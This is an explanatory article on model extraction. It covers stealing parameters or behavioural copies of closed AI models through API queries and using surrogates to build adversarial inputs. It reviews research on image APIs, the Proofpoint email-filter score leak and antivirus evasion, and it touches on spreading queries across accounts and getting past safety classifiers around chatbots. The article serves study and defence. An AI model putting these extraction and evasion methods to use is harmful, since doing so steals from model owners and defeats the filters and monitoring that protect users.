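# Stealing information about closed AI models and using it to attack them

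## What an outsider can learn about a closed model, and what an attack needs

A closed-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are secret. Outsiders can use such a model, like OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude models, only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. The secrecy protects an expensive asset, and developers also say that more information about a model makes it easier to attack.

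In model extraction, or model stealing, an attacker sends queries to a closed model, records the answers and uses them to infer the model's parameters, properties or behaviour. The attacker may want a copy to use or sell, or may want to study the model in order to make the original fail. Even if the theft succeeds, an attack on the original may not work, or may have been possible without the theft.

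### How a customer reaches a closed model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The customer's program sends text through an API, the interface between that program and the hosted model. The service splits the text into tokens, and the model turns the sequence into an internal vector whose length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. A final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, which yields one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

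p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The service picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models.

Most customers see only the model's text. Some APIs also return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the few most likely tokens, and some accept a logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the logits of tokens the customer chooses. Some providers sell fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private variant of the model on them. Services built on reasoning models may add a summary of the model's intermediate reasoning. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) says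 an outsider can also observe response times and embeddings (numerical representations of a text). The paper describes a gateway in front of the model that checks who is calling, limits the rate of requests, applies content policies and bills by the token.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box knowledge

Security researchers sort attackers by what they know about a system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send it queries. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know, for example, the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

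Labels such as "black-box" and "zero knowledge" are used loosely. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) studies a black-box attacker who cannot query the target at all, which is a harder setting than a paying API customer's. By contrast, *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, grants attackers with supposedly zero knowledge some knowledge of the training data, even if not the exact examples. For instance, someone attacking a face recogniser knows that it was trained on faces.

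Extraction moves an attacker along this scale. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) lists two routes to white-box knowledge, inside information and a staged attack that first reverse-engineers the model. It is less clear how much an attacker must learn before the knowledge helps. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, says partial knowledge can raise success rates significantly, but its examples, the architecture and access to similar training data, are large pieces of knowledge. It doesn't follow that a smaller fact, such as the width of one layer, would help.

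### Four things an attacker can extract

The most literal way to steal a model is to copy its exact parameters. Carlini and colleagues did this partially for two OpenAI models, recovering the last layer of each, up to a mathematical ambiguity that no query can resolve, but not the other layers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

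Properties are facts about the model as a whole, such as its width or the family of models it descends from. The two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, turned out to have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Learning that a company's chatbot is a fine-tuned version of a downloadable model would probably be more useful to an attacker than knowing its width, because the attacker could then download a closely related model.

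A numerical score shows how a model responds to one input, but it doesn't directly reveal anything about the model's internals. A spam filter that answers "spam, 0.93" still reveals more than one that answers only "spam", because the sender can change a word and see whether the number falls. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks such answers from least to most revealing: the top label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few labels, all scores, and all logits.

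A behavioural copy is a second model trained to answer as the target does. The attacker collects pairs (x, M(x)), where x is a query and M(x) is the target's answer, and trains a model M′ to minimise the total discrepancy between M′(x) and M(x). Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and copying a language model this way is distillation without the owner's consent. Jagielski and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They used it to label about 130,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection, and trained their own classifier on the answers. Their best copy reached 64.5% accuracy, against 62.5% for a model trained in the same way on ImageNet's public labels.

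Such a copy is called a surrogate when an attacker uses it in place of the target to prepare an attack. Any sufficiently similar model can serve as a surrogate, even one that was not extracted from the target.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Whether a copy is good depends on what it is for. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer, from fidelity, the share on which it gives the *target's* answer, right or wrong. Suppose a target labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly. A copy that labels all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. A copy that matches the target on every picture, including its ten mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity.

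Someone stealing a model to use as a product would take the more accurate copy, but an attacker doing reconnaissance wants the more faithful one, because the attacker is looking for the target's mistakes. A perfectly faithful copy, called functionally equivalent, agrees with the target on every possible input.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it, and ordinary test inputs can make a copy seem closer to the target than it is on other inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing, assuming the attacker had the target's training pictures and the details of its training setup. When only the random elements of training differed, fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, 67.1% on pictures altered to mislead the target, and 60.2% on random noise. (The altered pictures were prepared on the target, so 67.1% is not the rate at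 which an attack prepared on the copy would succeed.) Even copies that shared the target's random starting point and order of training examples reached only 73.6% on the altered pictures.

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) notes that an attacker can often train a copy of a model without knowing its architecture, but that earlier work found that knowing it improves the copy's fidelity. So a property that looks useless by itself may still help an attacker train a better surrogate.

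### Adversarial inputs, gradients and transfer

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a model produce an output its operator did not intend. The classic example is a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice, which an image classifier then assigns to the wrong class. A text that gets a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse is also an adversarial input.

The gradient makes it easy to search for an adversarial example. The attacker defines a loss, a number that grows as the model moves toward the wrong output. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase that number, and how much a small change would increase it. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims the result so that the picture stays within the permitted amount of change, and repeats. Anyone with the weights can compute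 the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. Someone without them could estimate it by changing one input value at a time, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and this crude method needs roughly one query for each, at every step. Text is harder to search this way because tokens are discrete. The attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, so the gradient gives only a rough ranking of which substitutions to try.

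Cleverer methods need far fewer queries. NIST describes attacks that estimate gradients from scores, and others that search along the boundary between two labels using only the model's final answer. Recent attacks typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can therefore do quite well without extracting anything beyond the model's answers.

Transfer offers another route. An adversarial input prepared on one model often works on a different one, so an attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate and send only the finished input to the target. Demontis and colleagues explain when this succeeds by treating the loss as approximately linear near the input. Let g be the target's gradient and ĝ the surrogate's. If the attacker moves a distance ε along ĝ, the target's loss changes by about

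ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ the angle between g and ĝ. The length measures how vulnerable the target is, and no amount of spying alters it. What extraction can improve is the angle: a more faithful surrogate should have gradients that point more nearly the target's way.

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, and found that attacks did transfer better from better-aligned surrogates. Simpler surrogates also typically did better than complex ones, because their loss varies less and the search is less likely to settle on a quirk of the surrogate. The closest imitation of a large model is therefore not always the best one for preparing an attack.

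### From a query to a failure of the whole system

An end-to-end attack starts from ordinary customer access and ends with a failure of the whole deployed system. Suppose an attacker wants a photo site to accept a picture that its filter should reject. The attacker must first get some information about the filter and turn it into a way to rank candidate pictures, then use that ranking to find a picture that works on a surrogate model or in a calculation. The picture must then work on the live filter and survive everything around it, such as compression on upload, a second classifier or a human moderator. The attacker has to do all this within a budget of money and queries, and before the site notices and closes the account.

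NIST describes extraction as often "a step toward other attacks", and reasons that preventing extraction can therefore prevent attacks that depend on it. This is clearly true for a full copy of the weights, but a partial extraction may not enable any further attack. A model's width is a single number and gives an attacker no direction in which to search. A language model's last layer is part of the gradient calculation, but to get from the logits back to the input, the attacker also needs every layer beneath it, which they don't have. Carlini and colleagues suggested that the stolen layer might improve other attacks and left the matter to future work.

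Chatbots often run inside a safeguard pipeline, in which separate classifiers check what goes into the model and what comes out. An attack must then work on the model and also get past the classifiers, which lowers its success rate. Suppose, to invent some figures, that half of the inputs prepared on a surrogate work on the live model and one in ten of those gets past the classifiers. The attack then succeeds 5% of the time, but a paper that tested the model alone would report 50%.

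Carlini and colleagues separately measure two parts of an attacker's budget, the tokens the attacker pays for and the number of queries. Under a rate limit, the number of queries determines how long the attack takes. An inexpensive attack may still take weeks, during which the provider can spot the pattern of queries.

### The gain from extraction

An attacker who extracts information about a model and then succeeds might have succeeded without it. The gain from extraction is the attack success rate with the extracted information minus the success rate of the best available attack without it. Both attacks should have the same query budget, which includes the queries used for extraction. The best attack without extraction may be a direct search with queries, or transfer from a model that anyone can download.

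The figures in the table are invented.

| Attack | Success with extraction | Success without extraction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| B | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| C | 60% | 65% | −5 points |

The extraction contributed almost nothing to attack A, although that attack looks the most alarming. If each rate came from 100 attempts, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so a 2-point gain could easily be chance. Attack B fails most of the time, but the stolen information made its success rate six times as high. In attack C, the extraction lowered the success rate because it used up queries that would have been more useful in a direct search.

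Whether extraction is worthwhile also depends on the number of attacks, because an attacker can extract the information once and reuse it. If extraction takes 100,000 queries and saves 900 on each later attack, it reduces the total number of queries only for someone who needs at least 112 adversarial inputs. Someone who needs ten would use fewer queries without it.

Published results seldom fit the definition neatly. Jagielski and colleagues carried out several steps of the attack in the laboratory. They recovered the weights of small two-layer networks almost exactly, using between about 600,000 and 4.8 million queries and assuming access to logits at full numerical precision. They then prepared adversarial pictures on the copies, and every one fooled the original. This is good evidence that a near-perfect copy gives near-perfect transfer. But they did not report a success rate for a surrogate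 built without querying the target. An ordinary network trained on the same public pictures might have done nearly as well, or much worse, so the benefit of the queries is unknown.

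## Copies of commercial image classifiers, 2016 to 2017

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, BigML and other firms were training models to order. A customer uploaded examples, the provider trained a model on them, and the customer queried the model through an API. Amazon and Google kept the parameters secret even from the customer who had supplied the data. Google and BigML let customers charge other people for queries.

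Two research teams attacked such services that year. One calculated the parameters of hosted models from their outputs, and the other trained surrogates and used them to make hosted models fail. Both teams attacked models they had created in their own accounts, so they stole nothing from anyone else, but they used only what an ordinary customer could see. The target models were small. Most of the images were handwritten digits, and some of the models worked on tables of numbers instead of images.

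### Solving for a model's parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, exploited the probabilities that services returned with their labels. Nearly every service they examined returned these probabilities, and Amazon gave them to 16 significant digits.

For a logistic regression, a simple model that all these services offered, such a number is almost a direct reading of the parameters. The model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

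p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of features, w the list of weights and β the constant. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and received p, so only w and β are unknown, and the equation is linear in them. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries determine them all.

A hypothetical model decides on loans from two features, income and debt, using the secret values w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = 0.5. Three queries are enough to find these three unknowns.

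| Query (income, debt) | Returned p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker now has the whole model, and three queries would have been enough even if the owner had trained it on a million loans.

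In tests on their own machines, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries to copy a two-class regression model, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input tested. On Amazon's live service, they attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with ten classes and 64 features, and therefore 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns. They recovered it with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents. A model that predicted people's incomes took 1,485 queries and 15 cents, because Amazon sorted numerical features into bins and the attackers first had to find the bins' edges. Amazon's documentation left out some of this processing, so the team guessed the missing details and checked each guess by testing whether the extracted copy matched the target.

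BigML's models for sale were decision trees, which have no such equation. A tree puts an input through a series of tests and gives every input that ends at the same leaf the same label and score. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf. They changed one feature at a time and narrowed down the value at which the score changed, which is the threshold of one of the tree's tests. They recovered the tests of a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves exactly, using 1,150 queries over about ten minutes.

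### Rounded scores and bare labels

A provider could make the equations less exact by rounding the probabilities. In the loan example, rounding to two decimals gives 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the attacker calculates w₁ ≈ 1.95, w₂ ≈ −0.98 and β ≈ 0.49. The copy's probabilities are slightly off, but the line at which the decision flips hardly moves, because w₁, w₂ and β all shrank by nearly the same factor.

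Tramèr and colleagues found much the same on their multi-class regressions. Rounding the scores to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack using only labels. Rounding protected decision trees better, because it can make two leaves with similar scores indistinguishable to the attacker. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack.

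Extraction still worked with the scores removed altogether, but it took more queries. The most efficient general method was to train a copy on a few labelled queries, query the target with new inputs the copy was least certain about, and retrain the copy with the resulting labels. Two-class linear models took 827 queries on average to reach 99% agreement, about 20 times as many as with scores. Multi-class regressions took 26,000 on average, about 100 times as many as with scores, which would still have cost only $2.60 at Amazon's prices. For a neural network with a single hidden layer of 20 units, 108,200 queries gave 99.16% agreement on test inputs, and choosing the queries strategically barely helped.

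Tramèr and colleagues described extraction as a step toward evading spam filters and malware detectors, but they did not test evasion. They tested whether a copy helps with a different attack, which reconstructs the faces used to train a recognition model. An earlier attack of this kind needed about 20,600 queries to the target for each face. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a copy of the same model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy, with results they could not tell by eye from those of the original. For one face, extraction takes twice as many queries as the direct attack. It takes fewer from the third face on, and 20 times fewer for all 40. This is an unusually clear measurement of how much extraction helps a later attack, though the team made it on a local model and the attack threatens privacy, not the correctness of the model's answers.

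### A surrogate built to find mistakes

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) made live models fail. Using only the labels a model returned, they aimed to train a surrogate good enough that adversarial inputs made for it would also fool the original. They did not try to recover the original's parameters. Their main target was a neural network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained image classifiers for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 pictures from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later received access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. MetaMind did not disclose the classifier's architecture or training method.

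The attack then went through a loop:

1. Collect a small seed set. Papernot and colleagues used 150 MNIST pictures that MetaMind had not seen, and in a second trial 100 digits that they drew on a laptop's trackpad.
2. Send the pictures to the API and record the labels.
3. Train a surrogate on the labelled pictures.
4. Make a new picture x′ from each picture x in the set, by the rule x′ = x + λ · sign(∂F_y/∂x). F_y is the surrogate's score for the label y that the target gave, and λ, the size of the step, was 0.1 on a scale where black and white pixels are 0 and 1.
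5. Add the new pictures to the set and return to step 2.

Step 4 moves each picture in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, because the surrogate needs more examples there to learn the shape of the target's boundary between labels. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random noise, but surrogates trained on the target's outputs learned nothing useful. Each round doubles the set of pictures, so six rounds turn 100 seeds into 6,400 queries.

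Once the researchers had a surrogate, they computed its gradient for each of 10,000 test digits and shifted every pixel by 0.3 in the direction that increased the surrogate's error. They judged that a person could still read the altered digits, then sent them to the hosted model. They repeated the experiment on Amazon's and Google's services with classifiers also trained on MNIST, this time using logistic regressions as well as neural networks as surrogates.

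| Hosted model | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Surrogate | Queries for the surrogate | Altered digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | neural network, MNIST seeds | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 94.97% | neural network, hand-drawn seeds | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% |
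| Google | 92% | logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | 92% | logistic regression | 6,400 | 92.05% |
| Google | 92% | logistic regression, refined loop | 2,000 | 97.72% |

(The 9,600 follows from doubling 150 seeds six times. The refined loop expands only a random sample of the pictures in later rounds and reverses the direction of the step from time to time.)

The surrogates were poor classifiers. The one built from hand-drawn digits classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet nearly four in five of the adversarial images made with it fooled MetaMind's model. Tramèr and colleagues, writing at the same time, noted that attacks could transfer from a surrogate that agreed with its target on roughly 80% of inputs, whereas they had been aiming for nearly 100%. Papernot and colleagues also needed far fewer queries. They point out that they trained surrogates with over 100,000 parameters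 on 2,000 queries, while Tramèr and colleagues used 108,200 queries to copy a network with 2,225 parameters.

Amazon's model turned out to be a logistic regression itself, which helps explain why it was so easy to fool. But *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which reports the same attacks on Amazon and Google, found that adversarial inputs also transfer between models built with different techniques.

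### How much the queries contributed

The misclassification rates include digits that the models would have got wrong anyway, but these account for at most about 5 percentage points at MetaMind and 8 at Amazon and Google. The size of the alteration matters more. On a target that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, shifting pixels by 0.5 caused errors 85.22% of the time, while shifting them by 0.25 did so only 22.35% of the time. They did not report how often random changes of the same size would cause errors in the hosted models.

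Papernot and colleagues also did not run a baseline without extraction on any of the three services. An obvious baseline was to train an ordinary classifier on MNIST's public labels, use it to prepare the altered digits, and send them to the services without first querying them to build a surrogate. The researchers knew from earlier work that such transfer often succeeds. They argued that real attackers seldom have a large labelled collection for the target's task. That is reasonable for a company's private malware detector, but handwritten digits are a poor test of the argument because anyone could download tens of thousands of them with labels. On Amazon's service, going from 800 to 6,400 queries raised the success rate by only a quarter of a percentage point. The rate at zero queries is missing, so the gain from extraction cannot be calculated.

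The other baseline is a direct attack that estimates the target's gradient from its scores. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that such attacks succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks on MNIST and on small colour photographs, and also worked on classifiers hosted by Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition.

Papernot and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to know the target's architecture. With pixels shifted by 0.4, attacks made with a surrogate that shared their local target's architecture succeeded 75.74% of the time, compared with 43.48% to 65.95% for eight surrogates with other architectures. The worst of the eight lacked convolutional layers, which are standard in image classifiers, so the fair comparison is with the best, whose success rate was about ten points lower than the matching surrogate's. The gap mostly closed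 with larger alterations, and they concluded that the choice of architecture matters little.

In another local test, a surrogate was more useful to the attacker than the target's own weights. Papernot and colleagues had trained the target on slightly altered pictures to harden it. They fooled it 10.12% of the time using its own gradient and 38.54% of the time using a surrogate's. The training had flattened the target's gradient near ordinary pictures, so a single step along it seldom changed the target's answer, while a step along the surrogate's gradient did so more often. (A white-box attacker who took several steps might well have done better than either.) When they trained the target on alterations as large as those in the attack, the surrogate's success rate fell to 1.31%.

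Papernot and colleagues carried out an end-to-end attack on Google's Prediction API, which trained a model on whatever its customer uploaded. The service consisted of only a small model. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Prediction API was a different product from Google's Cloud Vision service, which runs a model that Google trained on large amounts of its own data.

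### Exact recovery of small neural networks

Cryptographers have since extended the exact approach from regressions to neural networks, mostly ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A neuron switches on or off when the input crosses a certain boundary, and between these boundaries the whole network is linear.

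The attacker can find the ratio of a first-layer neuron's weights from the change in the output's gradient when the neuron switches on or off. For example, if the gradient is (1, 1) on one side of the boundary and (6, −9) on the other, the difference is (5, −10). This is a multiple of the neuron's weights, so they are in the ratio 1 to −2. The attacker must then work out on which side the neuron is active, a step called sign recovery, and go on to the next layer.

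Carlini and colleagues trace the method to Milli and colleagues. In 2019, Milli's group showed that an attacker able to read gradients can copy a two-layer ReLU network almost bit for bit. Jagielski and colleagues then did the same using gradients estimated from the model's outputs. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the attack to deeper networks and treated the weights like the secret key of a cipher. All these attacks needed the model's exact scores.

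An attacker who sees only labels has to look for bends in the surface in input space where the label changes, for example from "cat" to "dog". This surface is made of flat pieces and bends where it meets a neuron's boundary. The first method of this kind, in 2024, had a running time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons whose signs it had to recover. A faster one followed in 2025, with a running time that was supposed to grow only polynomially. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that this does not always hold. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and finding inputs where it switches becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes using the next layer to help recover such a neuron's weights.

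Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, report what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of a deep network trained on real data. Earlier tests of the 2025 method's sign-recovery step on trained models relied on looking at the models' internal states, and the later demonstration from labels alone used a network with artificially constructed weights. The new method recovers signs from data the attacker has already collected, without further queries. It got 506 of 510 signs right in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. *Normal Alignment* (2026), published the same month, describes another improved method for sign recovery.

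The networks that Ito and colleagues extracted from start to finish were narrower, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They have about 14,000 parameters if they take a full 784-pixel MNIST picture as input. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. This does not show how often a copy agrees with the original on pictures of digits, or whether adversarial inputs made using the copy would also fool the original.

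### The distance to language models

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why exact extraction does not work on production language models:

- These models take tokens as input, which rules out estimating gradients through tiny changes.
- They use functions other than ReLU.
- They contain components, such as the attention layers that combine information from different positions in a text, which the attacks cannot handle.
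- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far.
- Their APIs return scores with limited precision.

Researchers have since reduced some of these obstacles in the laboratory. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists recent attacks on networks with other functions and on convolutional networks, though extracting one common type of convolutional network from labels alone remains an open problem. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers. But Ito and colleagues still assume a fully connected ReLU network that accepts any list of real numbers and calculates with high precision. Their networks are also far smaller than large language models. The last layer of the narrowest LLaMA model holds 131 million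 numbers (4,096 × 32,000), over 9,000 times as many as one of their whole networks.

The surrogate attack did not need exact parameters, so most of these obstacles do not apply to it. It did need continuous inputs, because both the training loop and the final alteration shift every pixel by a fixed amount. The surrogate also had only ten labels to learn, whereas a surrogate for a chatbot has to imitate long answers to any question. MetaMind's service labelled every picture it received, but a provider today may watch for suspicious patterns of queries and place safety classifiers around the model. Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, as Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) note in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*. If the service uses safety classifiers, an attacker who trains a surrogate on its answers learns the combined behaviour of the model and its filters, often without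 knowing whether the model or a filter refused a request.

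## A copied email filter and copied antivirus models

Spammers and malware authors would benefit from copying the products that block them. These products are more complicated than the hosted digit classifiers of 2016. An antivirus product may combine a machine-learning model with signatures, which are patterns from known malware, and with rules about what a program does when it runs. The attacker sees only the combined verdict.

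### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Proofpoint sells a filter that checks a company's incoming email. In 2019 the filter wrote its scores into each message's header, technical information that mail programs usually hide. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that outsiders could sometimes read the scores by emailing a non-existent recipient at a customer's company, because the customer's mail server could reply with a failure notice that contained them.

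Will Pearce and Nick Landers worked at Silent Break Security, a consultancy that tests its clients' defences by attacking them. In *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), a talk at the DerbyCon security conference, they discussed how hired attackers could use machine learning. They also published code named Proof Pudding, which they say attacks Proofpoint's scoring system by stealing scored datasets and creating "a copy-cat model for abuse" (Pearce and Landers, 2019, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*).

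MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, lists the case in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the copy of the entry in PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, the header contained several scores, and the researchers chose one called "mlxlogscore" because it was related to the scores for spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer messages. The researchers reduced each email to a list of its words, ignoring their order, and trained a neural network to predict the score from the words.

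They then searched the copy for the words that influenced its predictions most. Words such as "asset" and "calculation" went with good scores, while "software" and "unsub" went with bad ones. A header gives only one score for a whole message, but the copy let them estimate how much each word mattered.

Pearce and Landers certainly collected scores and trained a copy, and they published the code. There is much less evidence that they got malicious emails past the live filter. The ATLAS entry says they wrote malicious emails that received better scores from the real system, "hence bypassing it", but gives no number of emails or success rate. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the case's entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, describes emails that receive preferable scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails", which leaves open whether any were delivered. It rates the severity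 as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The rating counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it reflects the leaked scores rather than a defeated filter.

### Proofpoint's objections

Proofpoint did not deny that outsiders could copy the score, but it disputed how much the score mattered. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the filter as marking an email as spam when its overall score is too low. Proofpoint replied that mlxlogscore was an interim result inside one spam engine, and that the product did not use it directly to block spam or at all to detect malware. The vast majority of customers also ran a second spam engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy trained on old scores would soon be out of date.

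These are reasonable objections, but Proofpoint published no test of them. An interim score may still influence the final decision, and a filter's rules can change often without changing how it scores most words. To settle the matter, someone would have to send two sets of emails through a filter in normal use, one written with the copy's help and one without, and count how many of each were delivered.

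It is also unclear how much the copy helped beyond the leaked scores themselves. An attacker who gets a score back for each message can use the scores to search for one that gets past the filter, without training a copy. But with a copy, the attacker can try thousands of versions without sending any of them, so the defender has less to notice. MITRE likewise says that some attack preparation can happen offline, where it is difficult to counter.

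Proofpoint did not announce a change to the product. It advised customers to turn on a feature that rejects mail for non-existent recipients before it reaches their own servers, which prevents the failure notices. Customers could also stop the filter from adding the scores to headers, which Proofpoint said would not make it less effective.

### Copies of antivirus programs

An antivirus program usually gives only a verdict of malicious or harmless, not a score. The 2021 survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* cites an early method for copying a remote malware detector that gives only verdicts. Rigaki and Garcia's *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions* (2022) tested copying and evasion together on real products.

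Rigaki and Garcia had seven targets. Three were malware classifiers that anyone can download, one trained on 600,000 files and the other two on a collection of about 20 million. The other four were commercial antivirus programs, which they anonymized as AV1 to AV4. All four were among the top-scoring products for home users and came from companies that say they use machine learning. Rigaki and Garcia installed each antivirus program on a virtual machine and had it scan files without running them.

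The researchers limited themselves to 25,000 queries for each public classifier and 4,000 for each antivirus program. They trained each surrogate in rounds, mostly on files it had classified with low confidence, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done. The best surrogates matched the public classifiers on 97.8% to 99.1% of test files. For the antivirus programs, the best method combined the 4,000 verdicts with EMBER, a public collection of labelled examples, and gave the verdicts 80% of the weight in training.

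| Target | Best surrogate's agreement with the target | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 97.37% | 98.20% |
| AV2 | 99.00% | 99.94% |
| AV3 | 98.58% | 99.47% |
| AV4 | 96.93% | 96.91% |

The agreement is less impressive when compared with the right-hand column. A perfect malware detector built without access to AV2 would agree with it on 99.94% of the files, more often than the copy did. AV1 misclassified 1.80% of the files, and its copy misclassified 0.89%. If they had shared no errors, they would have disagreed on 2.69% of the files. They actually disagreed on 2.63%, so the copy had learned to detect malware but had learned almost none of AV1's particular mistakes.

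Much of the copies' agreement with the four programs seems to have come from the public examples. The same kind of network reached only 79% to 83% agreement when it was trained on the verdicts alone.

### Evasion with and without a copy

Rigaki and Garcia then used two published methods for altering malware so that it still works but looks different to a detector. Both methods try many changes and use a detector's output to choose among them. That detector can be the target or a surrogate, so the researchers could compare attacks guided by each.

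Surrogates of one type produced files that evaded two of the public classifiers 35% to 70% of the time. With the better method, files from most surrogates evaded AV1 and AV3 more than 40% of the time. No surrogate did very well against AV2 or AV4, even though AV2's surrogate had the highest agreement of the four. So agreement on ordinary files was a poor predictor of whether a surrogate would help with evasion.

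Malware prepared directly on the target evaded it more often than malware prepared on a surrogate. Rigaki and Garcia still recommend surrogates for attacks on antivirus programs, because direct attacks are slow and a program connected to the internet can easily reveal them to its maker.

One of the two methods needs 210 queries for each file, so 4,000 queries are enough to attack only 19 files directly. A surrogate therefore saves queries only if the attacker has more than 19 files. Rigaki and Garcia later combined the two stages in *Enhancing Cybersecurity with MEME*, so that the attacker trains the surrogate while producing the evasive files.

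A third option is to use somebody else's detector and never query the target. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) cites results for the other of the two methods, which evaded commercial antivirus programs 32% to 48% of the time. Files prepared on ordinary machine-learning classifiers, however, evaded commercial programs at most 7% of the time. If these results are right, the 40% that surrogates achieved against AV1 and AV3 is a real improvement over using an unrelated model, but its size is uncertain because the products, files and methods differed.

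### Why these products were easy to study

Each surrogate had only one task, either deciding whether a file was malicious or rating how suspicious an email was. For malware, the attacker can also download millions of correctly labeled examples. Most questions put to a chatbot, by contrast, have no single correct answer to learn from.

The attacker also got clear feedback. Proofpoint's header included a score that rose or fell with the email's wording, much like the token scores that some language-model services have returned. The antivirus programs gave only a verdict, but a surrogate trained on verdicts produces a score, which Rigaki and Garcia mention as a reason to train one.

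Above all, the antivirus programs were easy to test in private. A customer can install one on a spare computer, disconnect it from the internet and scan files all day. The maker does not see the queries and cannot close the account to stop them. Someone copying a hosted model, however, has to send every query to its owner.

### Eleven antivirus products in 2026

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, used such access on a much larger scale to copy eleven products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and McAfee. They scanned altered versions of each malicious file to find the bytes on which the verdict depended. 93% of the files had fewer than 20 such bytes. They then trained a surrogate for each product to predict both the verdict and the location of these bytes in files it had not been trained on.

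The surrogates agreed with the products on 97.43% of test files on average. This time the surrogates reproduced some of the products' own mistakes. The products were right about only 91.46% of the files on average, so a perfect detector would have agreed with them less often than the surrogates did. F-Prot was right about 66% of the files, and its surrogate agreed with it on 98%.

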